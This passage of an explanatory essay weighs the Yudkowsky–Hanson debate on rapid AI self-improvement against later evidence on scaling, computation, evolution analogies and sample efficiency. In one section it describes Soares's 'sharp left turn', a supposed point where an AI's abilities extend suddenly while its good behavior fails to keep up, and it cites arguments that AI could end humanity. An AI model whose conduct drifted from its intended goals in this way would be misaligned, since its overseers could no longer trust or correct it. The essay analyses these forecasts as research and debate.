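Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Within wide limits, design details such as the number of layers made little difference. In 2013 Yudkowsky had argued against the idea that every gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing power. The scaling laws match that idea almost exactly for prediction with a fixed design. But prediction is not the same as ability. GPT-3 could reliably add two-digit numbers, while a version with about a hundredth of its parameters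 rarely could.

Two years later, DeepMind found that developers had been training their models on too little text. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and used the same amount of computation, but it performed better because it trained on more than four times as much text.

### Scoring the debate in 2023

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn published *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review that scored the debate prediction by prediction.

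| Question | Whose view did better | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Modern systems have no need of it |
| Would AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI advanced, and emulation seemed as distant as in 2008 |
| Can AI systems exchange knowledge easily? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers reuse and even merge trained networks |
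| Do improvements to one system help others? | Hanson, who said yes | A better Transformer helps with speech, images and text |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computation? | Hanson, who doubted it | Progress depended on huge increases in computation |
| Does the right architecture make human content unimportant? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero discarded it, but GPT-4 depends on it |
| Do simple architectures generalize widely? | No verdict | They seem to, but Yudkowsky had not clearly predicted it |
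| Are a few insights enough? | Hanson, on the most natural reading | Recent progress came from many small improvements |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had probably done a little better. The result depends on how one counts the rows, because several measure nearly the same thing, and the two on sharing both favor Hanson.

Readers disputed the rows on sharing. Some replied that developers usually train new models from scratch, and that averaging two networks works only if they began as copies of the same one. Others noted that researchers had connected image networks to language models. Evidence from January 2025 favors Hanson. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics. Yudkowsky had expected the thoughts of different AIs to be like different languages, but the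 smaller models learned from R1 through ordinary text. Secrecy does limit the spread of improvements. OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it was trained.

In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky said that events had gone even further in his direction, and away from Hanson's, than he had argued in the debate. He recalled arguing that people can design cars although no part of the brain evolved for it, which suggested that one architecture could cover many fields. He said GPT-3 had then generalized more widely than he had expected, with a simpler design. 1a3orn searched the collected debate and did not find the car argument. The debate does contain a related prediction, that an AI able to do biology research as well as people could also learn many other jobs, but this concerns how broad such a system would be, not how simple.

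An earlier dispute had raised some of the same issues. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's forecasts special weight. One of his examples was the scenario in the collected debate (p. 436) in which a small team with a few deep insights builds a self-improving AI in a basement. When Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had advanced nanotechnology (p. 400).

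Garfinkel thought such an extreme forecast needed much better support than it got. The main reasons he found for it in the debate, such as the small size of the genome and the gap between humans and chimpanzees, make it plausible that a compact design for a mind exists. They do not show that a small team could find such a design, or that it would run on a small computer.

Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and critics objected that such a list cannot measure a track record. One commenter thought deep learning had vindicated Yudkowsky, because a few dozen lines of code now solved problems across many fields, whereas Hanson had expected each field to need its own specialized system. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too confident that many modules would be needed, but thought Hanson had been closer to the truth about computation and data.

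### Simple, general architectures

On this question Yudkowsky's view has held up better, even if he did not state it clearly at the time, and the evidence has grown since 2023. In 2024 DeepMind needed two specialized systems, one of them only for geometry, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. By late 2026 general-purpose models had solved open research problems in mathematics and could complete software projects that take a skilled person days. Hanson had argued that AlphaGo Zero was only a narrow tool, but that argument does not apply to these newer models.

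The finished products are more complicated than the networks inside them. Developers add search engines, programming tools and several stages of training. 1a3orn cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred small changes.

One large insight may still account for much of the progress. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improve a system could change Hanson's view of intelligence. The Transformer may be such an example. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and attributed most of those they could explain to the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer. But the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it would have been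 much less useful to a team with one computer in a basement.

The success of simple architectures supports the feasibility claim. If a short design can learn a wide range of skills, a search by small improvements could plausibly find one. That success doesn't support the headroom claim, because natural selection might have found a good simple design too.

### How much computation was needed

Hanson was much closer on this point. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken a 2008 desktop computer doing 30 billion a second some 330,000 years. Newer methods get more from each operation, but developers have used the gains to build better models. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, became famous for its low cost, yet training it took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars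 a year, mostly on data centers.

But Yudkowsky's desktop estimate was for running a well-designed mind, and running a network takes far less computation than training it. The same 2008 desktop could have done the arithmetic for one GPT-3 token in about 12 seconds, although the model would not have fit in its memory. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which can work through hard mathematics problems on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training it took more than 200,000 hours of specialized chip time. A small computer can therefore run a capable system, but nobody has found a way to produce such a system without a huge amount of computation.

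Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI's dependence on computation was "due to cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not a fact about computer science. Better researchers might have found a method that needed less computation. But the same explanation would fit however much computation AI had needed, so it can't be used to defend the prediction.

This verdict matters for the headroom claim because Yudkowsky's low estimate rested partly on the idea that the brain wastes most of its work. If much more efficient designs were easy to find, some of the thousands of people looking for them should have come closer to a human-level mind on a desktop. Their failure is weaker evidence about whether such designs exist, since today's networks may themselves be crude.

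### Human-made content

Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's view of content fits what happened. Hanson was right that broadly capable machines would inherit an enormous amount of human knowledge. GPT-4 learned from a large share of what people have written, and 1a3orn notes that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists more people for data than for architecture. But Hanson had also dismissed the idea that the right design could reach human-level intelligence from raw data, and language models came close to that. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to catch up with human knowledge by absorbing the internet. Language models did, but they got most of their abilities from the text, rather than just adding its facts to a mind that already worked.

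Since 2025, models have depended less on human examples in some fields. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, without showing it worked solutions written by people. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, except that R1-Zero started from a network already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, which is much easier in mathematics than in management or medicine.

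By 2026 models had solved open problems, which shows that they can go beyond human knowledge, at least in mathematics. But they still start from that knowledge, and no system has reached comparable breadth from only the equivalent of a game's rules.

The need for content is not evidence that evolution designed the brain badly. People also get most of their knowledge from other people, and a child raised without language or teaching would not work out mathematics, however well designed the child's brain was.

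## Is evolution the right comparison for training an AI?

In his 2007 essays, Yudkowsky compared natural selection with a human programmer. Deep learning involves both a programmer and a blind search, and the finished model can learn a new task from a few examples in its input. Natural selection could correspond to any of several parts of this process, and what its weakness implies about AI depends on which part it is compared to.

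### Three mappings

| What plays evolution's role | What plays the role of a lifetime | Implication for headroom | Implication for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run, in which gradient descent shapes the model | One use of the finished model | A search without foresight built the model, so the model may be crude | Progress could jump if models begin to learn in use much faster than training teaches them |
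| The researchers, who write the learning program | The training run | If evolution designed the brain's way of learning badly, researchers could design a better one | Progress keeps pace with research, and accelerates if AIs do the research |
| An automatic search over learning programs, which tests each one in a full training run | One of those training runs | The search shares evolution's weaknesses, so it may also miss the best programs | Progress is slow while every trial starts from nothing, and jumps if trials begin to pass on what they learned |

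Suppose a chatbot learns an invented word during a conversation. Under the first mapping, the chatbot is like a child learning a word, and the months of training beforehand are like the evolution of the child's brain. Under the other two, training is like childhood, and the conversation is like a brief episode in adult life.

### Who designs the learning program?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that researchers play evolution's role in the analogy. He compared the human genome to the code that trains an AI, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained model. Engineers write the code, so he called the process "intelligent design, not evolution".

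Byrnes was arguing against a particular forecast of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. On that forecast, people will run an automatic search, the search will do the real design work, and the resulting mind will be able to go on learning without the search, as the human brain can. He thought two of these might be true of AGI, but not all three.

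One of his reasons was that a single test of a learning algorithm can take weeks on a supercomputer. At one test a month, ten years of searching would produce 120 results, which is very little information for designing an unfamiliar algorithm. Automatic search works best on programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs, whereas the principles of learning algorithms are simple enough for people to work out.

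He also expected the products of such a search to run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. If a mind needs to sort lists, training may produce a roundabout way to sort by multiplying matrices, but an engineer who knew this could use the chip's much faster built-in operations.

People designed the Transformer and the procedures that train it, so Byrnes was largely right about who writes the learning programs. But he doubted that training could produce a system that both knows a great deal and can keep learning by itself. He argued that a model that knows a textbook by heart gains little from learning how to read one, and that its makers would in effect have to solve the problem of learning twice. GPT-3 already combined knowledge with learning to some extent, and its successors do so much more. Gradient descent produced their ability to learn from examples in the input, without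 anyone writing it. So the second mapping fits the program that people run, and the first fits much of what happens inside the model.

### The genomic bottleneck and pretraining

The right comparison also depends on what evolution gives a newborn animal. The genome can hold only a tiny fraction of an adult brain's wiring, a constraint the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. He argued that animals are still born with much of their behavior in place, because evolution has compressed useful wiring into rules for growing a brain. This inborn structure lets them learn quickly. In his view, training a neural network corresponds to both evolution and individual learning, so comparing it only with learning during a lifetime is misleading.

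Neural networks can store far more information than the human genome. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, more than 450 times the genome's capacity, and training adjusts all of them directly. Gradient descent can therefore store facts in the network, whereas the genome mostly had to hold ways of acquiring them. Byrnes saw this limit as the reason brains became good at learning, since an animal could understand the world in detail only by learning about it. A search that can store terabytes of knowledge is under much less pressure to find a good learner.

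This complicates the headroom claim. Because of the bottleneck, selection acted mainly on compact rules for growth and learning, and it had hundreds of millions of years to refine them. The rules may still be far from the best possible, but they are the part of the brain we would least expect to be poorly optimized.

In 2025 two AI researchers disagreed about whether pretraining can do for an AI what evolution did for animals. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have supplied most of that skill. Karpathy said that nobody knows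 how to rerun evolution, but that imitating documents from the internet is a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn more.

Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair challenge, but replied that pretraining both fills the model with facts and develops internal procedures for solving problems. He suspected that the facts sometimes get in the way, and he hoped researchers could remove many of them and keep what he called the "cognitive core". That would bring the model closer to what comes through the genomic bottleneck.

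In September, Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton* that imitating people gives a model a good basis for learning from experience. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", disagreed, answering that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so nothing that could count as prior knowledge. Animals learn by predicting events and by trial and error, and he thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

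The results so far favor Karpathy on the practical question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved at mathematics through trial and error, but it started from a pretrained model. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that start from human knowledge, as happened in Go. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

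Sutton also told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital mind could learn once and copy what it learned to others. He thought this ability to copy knowledge would matter much more than learning from people. An essay from two years earlier had explained humanity's sudden rise entirely in terms of this loss of learning between generations.

### Learning that died with the learner

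The essay was a reply to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague. In 2022 Soares had predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behavior fails to keep up. People who expect one often cite human history. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and the brain then produced civilization in what was, for evolution, an instant. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepted that this jump happened but traced it to a peculiarity of evolution:

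1. Animals learn throughout their lives. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation.
2. Selection updates the genome once in that time.
3. When the animals die, what they learned disappears.
4. Humans began to pass some of their learning on through culture. If only one ten-thousandth of it survives, each generation still adds about 120,000 updates' worth.

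Pope concluded that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Brains could have improved smoothly all along, with few visible results until learning began to accumulate.

His figure counts one update of one brain as equal to a whole generation of selection. That understates selection, which acts on every animal in the population and may change many genes at once. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise ratio, because even if a generation of selection equalled a thousand brain updates, culture would still be about 120 times faster.

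Pope argued that AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, after tuning the method on small models, whereas evolution ran billions of short lifetimes and threw away the results. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but the new model uses far more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so there is little to gain by saving their work. Pope saw no unused reserve in AI comparable to the billionfold one that culture let humans use. He compared using human evolution to predict a jump in AI to worrying that new cars will explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps.

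He still thought AI might advance very quickly, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they gather new data that teaches them useful skills. In the first case, progress would accelerate sharply around the time AIs contribute more than people do. He expected either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and expected that researchers could study both in advance on weaker systems.

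### Could AI have a jump of its own?

Pope's account overstates how much learning was lost at death. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, so some learning was passed on long before humans existed. That leaves the question of why the amount passed on grew so much only in the human lineage. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on experiments about how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying it correctly, the skill reaches about ten people in a row before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it reaches about twenty, and at 99 percent about a hundred. Ngo argues that small, steady gains in memory or imitation can therefore have a sudden effect on culture, and that AI may have similar thresholds.

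AI also probably still lacks some of what culture gave humans. When Patel put Pope's argument to Karpathy, he answered, "Yes and no." Karpathy said that models inherit human writing but had no culture of their own. As examples of what such a culture could include, he imagined a huge notebook that a model edits as it works, or books that models write for other models.

On the first mapping, AI also has a counterpart to loss at death, because what a model works out during a conversation is gone when the conversation ends, unless it leaves notes or its developers train on the transcript. Models keep much more detail per token about their current input than about their training data, and Patel estimated the ratio at 35 million to one for one version of Meta's Llama 3. Developers recover some of this learning, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on examples from R1. Nobody knows how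 much would be worth keeping, and most conversations probably contain little that is new. Still, while Pope's argument shows that the human jump need not repeat within the training run, it doesn't rule out a smaller jump once models can retain what they learn in use.

In the later essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thought Pope had explained only one of the three parts of cultural progress. Pope covered how people produce and pass on ideas, but people also have to pick out the good ideas and build on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. Byrnes thought the AI models available in January 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, partly because they had no way to delete a mistaken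 belief permanently, as a new edition of a textbook does.

Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so at least in that field they can tell good ideas from bad well enough to go beyond what people knew. Whether their discoveries accumulate still depends largely on someone recording the results or training models on them. Byrnes also objects that culture was more than a single gain, because people with much the same brains have kept making faster progress, and this is harder for Pope to answer. Byrnes imagined a designer who made humans 100,000 years ago and comes back today. She would be astonished, and he expected her to be even more astonished if she came back after another 100,000 years.

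### The chimpanzee comparison

In 2008, Yudkowsky had emphasized the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained that gap differently in a 2018 essay on how fast AI will advance. In the passage Ngo quotes, Christiano argued that selection had not favored chimpanzees that were better at technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but selection did little to favor those changes until human ancestors came to live in a way that rewarded them. The blogger Scott Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before remembering to open a sales department. AI developers, by contrast, always want their systems to be more useful, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

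Ngo doubted that developers would be so much more attentive than evolution. He was only 30 percent confident that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AIs. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. He also asked whether anyone who had never seen a culture would have predicted that chimpanzees would gain so much from one. And developers steer their systems only indirectly. GPT-3, for example, picked up useful skills by learning to predict text.

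Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021. In Alexander's account, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are of little use because their abilities are not general. Selection shaped human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear plant. He granted that AI's path should look "at least somewhat different", since developers were already aiming at generality, but he did not think this meant AI would spend a long time being nearly as general as people and moderately useful.

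Alexander also tried converting evolutionary time into AI time. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to AI research since 1955, then the seven million years from the chimpanzee split to modern humans correspond to about one year. He rightly called the comparison forced, since a conversion based on computation or on the number of designs tested would give a different answer, and biology gives no reason to prefer one conversion over another. He concluded that the chimpanzee case deserves little weight.

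### Why Yudkowsky and Soares still cite the human case

Soares's version of the argument is that a skill can reach well beyond the training that produced it. In the 2022 essay that Byrnes quotes, he expects an AI to master physics or bioengineering without training for its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

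Yudkowsky argued that this should hold for machines as well. Reality contradicts false beliefs in every field and exposes bad ways of forming beliefs. A simple search that rewards success, whether natural selection or gradient descent, will therefore tend to produce methods of thinking that work widely. His argument depends on what the search finds, not on how wasteful it is, so Pope's point about discarded lifetimes doesn't answer it.

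The breadth of today's language models supports the argument up to a point. Human evolution shows that broad ability can come from a narrow kind of selection, but it is poor evidence of how suddenly broad ability will appear in a system whose training already covers most of what people have written.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, because no engineer chose their parameters or understands them. In this comparison, training plays the role of evolution. They use natural selection mainly to argue about what AIs will want, a separate question from how capable AIs can become.

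### What evolution's weakness still implies

If training is compared to evolution, Yudkowsky's arithmetic about the spread of genes doesn't apply to AI, because gradient descent computes a direction of change for every parameter at every step. The feasibility claim carries over well, since a search without understanding has again produced broad abilities. But anyone who infers that the brain is crude because a mindless search built it should infer the same about AI models. Neither process had foresight, so its absence can't show whether brains or AI models are better.

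Yudkowsky's contrast between a planner and a blind search holds up best when evolution is compared with human researchers. Researchers went from the first neural networks that could learn to the Transformer in about sixty years, whereas the first brains evolved more than 500 million years ago. This favors the speed claim, although researchers could imitate working brains and left most of the detailed design to gradient descent. For the headroom claim, evolution's weakness is a reason to look for a better learning method than the brain's, but only a direct comparison with how the brain learns could show that researchers have found one. The comparison doesn't support the recursion claim, because evolution offers no example of researchers who can redesign themselves.

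If evolution is an outer loop around lifetimes of learning, its most wasteful failing was that nearly all of that learning was lost. This loss can explain the speed of human culture without assuming any flaw in the brain, so it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that small improvements in a brain's design have enormous effects. An automatic search over learning programs would also lose what was learned in each trial if it started every trial from nothing, but its designers, unlike evolution, could save the results.

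## Brains and trained networks compared on data and computation, up to 2026

The mathematical discoveries and long software projects of the 2026 models don't settle the headroom claim, because those models learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Designed systems may have a better way of learning than the brain, or they may only have surpassed it by using more data and computation. To find out which, we have to measure how much data and computation each learner used as well as what it can do.

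### Data, computation and capability

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one student can conjugate a new Spanish verb after ten examples and another needs a thousand, the first is a hundred times as sample-efficient, even if the second finishes in less time and eventually scores higher.

A design can save computation by using more data, as DeepMind's Chinchilla did. Developers had little reason to mind, because internet text was cheap and chips were expensive. For a brain, data is the scarcer resource, because its neurons work all day anyway but a person can hear only so many words in a lifetime.

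A fair comparison should also hold capability fixed, but nobody can do this exactly because people and AI systems have different abilities. Leading models have broader knowledge than any person, but no AI system has learned to drive from a few dozen hours of lessons, as teenagers do.

### A human lifetime against a training run

Children have heard about 50 million words by age five, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). At the same rate, a twenty-year-old has heard about 200 million. Households differ widely in how much they talk, and reading adds more, so a particular person's total could be anywhere from 100 million to a billion.

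Some Chinese developers publish how much text they train their models on. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so Qwen3 processed some 27 trillion words, or 135,000 times as many as the twenty-year-old.

For computation, the usual starting point is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. He asked how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. One of his methods was to count the signals that cross the brain's connections and estimate the arithmetic needed to reproduce the effect of each. This gave him a range of 10^13 to 10^17, and he thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Twenty years last about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so the total is

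10^15 × 6.3 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations

The research institute Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

| | Person by age 20 | Model in training | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2 × 10^8 | 2.7 × 10^13 (Qwen3) | 135,000 | 11,000 to 270,000 |
| Operations | 6 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 800 | 8 to 80,000 |

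The low end of the range for words assumes DeepSeek's smaller total and a person who has taken in a billion words. The range for operations reflects only the uncertainty about the brain, and it may be too narrow, since Carlsmith gave a small probability to figures above 10^21 per second. The training figure is also out of date. Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year. An undisclosed run at the end of 2026 could therefore use ten times as much computation.

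But a capable model doesn't need a training run that large. V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, only five times the central estimate for a person. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second instead of 10^15, V3 used less computation than a person's brain does by age twenty. So we can't be confident that AI models need more computation than people do, though they clearly use far more text.

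The ratio for words overstates the difference in one respect, because a person never tries to learn most of what is in Qwen3's training text. A fairer comparison would be with 135,000 young adults, who have heard as many words between them. They would include nurses, electricians, programmers and speakers of several languages. Together they would know a great deal that isn't captured in the model, though the model might well do better on textbook knowledge.

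People also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a child takes in more data through its eyes than a language model gets from text. About two million nerve fibers run from the eyes to the brain. If each carried roughly one byte per second, they would deliver 8 × 10^14 bytes over twenty years of waking life, several times the size of Qwen3's text. Much of this data is repetitive, since a scene hardly changes from one moment to the next. Children born blind learn language and mathematics without it, so vision can't be the main reason people need so few words.

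### Learning language from 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child hears. Researchers train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. Since 2025 the rules have also limited the total number of words a model reads during training, including repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that reading a thousand-word article ten times counts as ten thousand words, and that the limit in the larger division is a billion.

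The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Bazin and colleagues report a best score of 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. People score about 90 percent individually and 96 percent when researchers pool their answers.

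The models are therefore not far behind on ordinary grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Basic grammar evidently doesn't require trillions of words, so most of a leading model's training text must go toward teaching it knowledge and rarer skills.

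The small models do much worse on constructions that children master despite seldom hearing them. Turning "the boy who is tall is happy" into a question requires moving the second "is" to the front, not the first, and children rarely get this wrong. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that people are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. On a test of constructions like these, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on five times as much text didn't help. Children have adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing 50 million words, while a BabyLM model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, twenty times as many.

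Unlike GPT-3, these models also do not learn reliably from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the circuits for this ability formed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more language than most people hear in their lives.

Progress has been uneven. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word division had a higher overall average than the organizers' best version of the previous year's winner. In May 2026, the best English BLiMP score on the new leaderboard was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). An entry described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) led the same division with 59.54 percent on a test of world knowledge, on which guessing would score 50 percent.

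Surprisingly, models did about as well on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after training on Wikipedia as after training on conversations with children. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn by different computations. The evidence isn't decisive, because small children also learn to talk in societies where, as the paper notes, adults seldom speak directly to them.

Most BabyLM entrants have modest resources, so their results don't show how much a larger effort could achieve. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. They used much larger models, trained them repeatedly on the same text with stronger safeguards against memorization, and combined the predictions of several models. With these changes, they needed only about a fifth as much text to match the performance of their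 standard method. Developers had clearly left some sample efficiency unused, but a fivefold gain is small compared with a gap of ten-thousandfold or more.

The headroom claim concerns the quality of evolution's design, which includes whatever a child is born with. For that claim, it is fair to compare a network that starts from random numbers with a child whose brain evolution has prepared for language. If the question were which learning rule is better, it would be reasonable to call the comparison unfair.

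### Two hours of play

In simple video games, designed learners have come to need as little data as people do. The gap was still large in 2015, when DeepMind published a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. The program trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play, while the human tester DeepMind compared it with had practiced each game for about two hours.

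Other researchers then limited their programs to 100,000 actions, also about two hours of play. In 2021 a team from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109 percent of the human score across 26 games. It learned to predict how each game would respond and used the predictions to plan its moves, so it learned more from each minute of play. Later programs have done better. In 2022 another Berkeley team used a related method to teach a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour, with no prior training in simulation.

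These results understate the programs' achievement in one way, because the tester already knew that keys open doors and ladders are for climbing. When Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game in 2018 to hide clues of this kind, people took more than twenty minutes to finish it instead of about two. But each Atari program learns one game and starts from nothing on the next, while the tester played all of them with the same brain.

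The programs closed this gap within six years through better design rather than more play. This is evidence for the headroom claim, but only for narrow tasks with a clear score.

### How fast the designs are improving

Designed learners also keep getting better at using computation. Epoch AI calls these gains algorithmic progress, by which it means improvements in algorithms, data and training techniques that let a model reach the same ability with less computation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes collects three well-known estimates:

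- Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halves about every eight months.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency improves about fourfold a year.
- Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain, but in the cost of running a model, not of training it.

Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. He thinks much of Epoch's figure comes from the Transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale, so the same invention seems to produce new progress every year. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains that come from better chips. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He says he is far from an expert on the subject.

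His best example is nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
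| Better training text | 8 |

He guessed the factors so that they would multiply to 600, but better text plausibly accounted for a large part of the saving. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat on carefully selected educational material.

Other estimates are far higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computation needed to match earlier models might be falling sixtyfold a year. One commenter thought that was too high, but that threefold was too low. An essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI progress.

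The differences affect how soon a training run could match Grok 4 with the computation a human brain has done by age twenty, which is 1/800 of what Grok 4's training used. If the computation required halves every eight months, this takes between six and seven years. If efficiency grows 30 percent a year, it takes more than 25. Neither figure applies to data. A method that saves computation may use more text, as Chinchilla did, so these trends aren't evidence that AI models are approaching human sample efficiency.

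### Could backpropagation be better than the brain's method?

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the makers of AlexNet, spent much of his career looking for a way the brain might do something like backpropagation. Neuroscientists have found no mechanism that carries exact slopes backward through layers of neurons. In 2023, Hinton said he had come to suspect that backpropagation was a better algorithm than the one the brain uses.

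His main argument was that backpropagation seemed to pack far more knowledge into each connection than the brain does. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models at a trillion at most, yet he judged that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He also pointed out that many copies of a network can train on different material and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their parameters. People have to pass on what they know in sentences, which is much slower.

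These advantages are real, but neither is in sample efficiency. GPT-4 held more knowledge than any person partly because it was trained on more text than any person has read. Hinton himself has suggested that brains and networks solve different problems. A twenty-year-old's brain has about 160,000 connections for every second of life so far, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 tokens for each. A learner with many connections and little experience has to learn a lot from each experience, whereas a learner with few connections and a vast amount of text has to compress what it learns. Each method may be good at its own problem, in which case neither is better overall.

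Hinton also answered the point about data. He argued that the fair test is how quickly a trained model learns something new, since an adult learning a new task also relies on years of earlier learning. On that test, models often need only a few examples. This comparison treats training as the counterpart of evolution and childhood combined, which is reasonable for judging how useful a finished model is. But it leaves out the 27 trillion words that made the quick learning possible, and those are what matter for judging the learner's design.

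### A better algorithm still to be found

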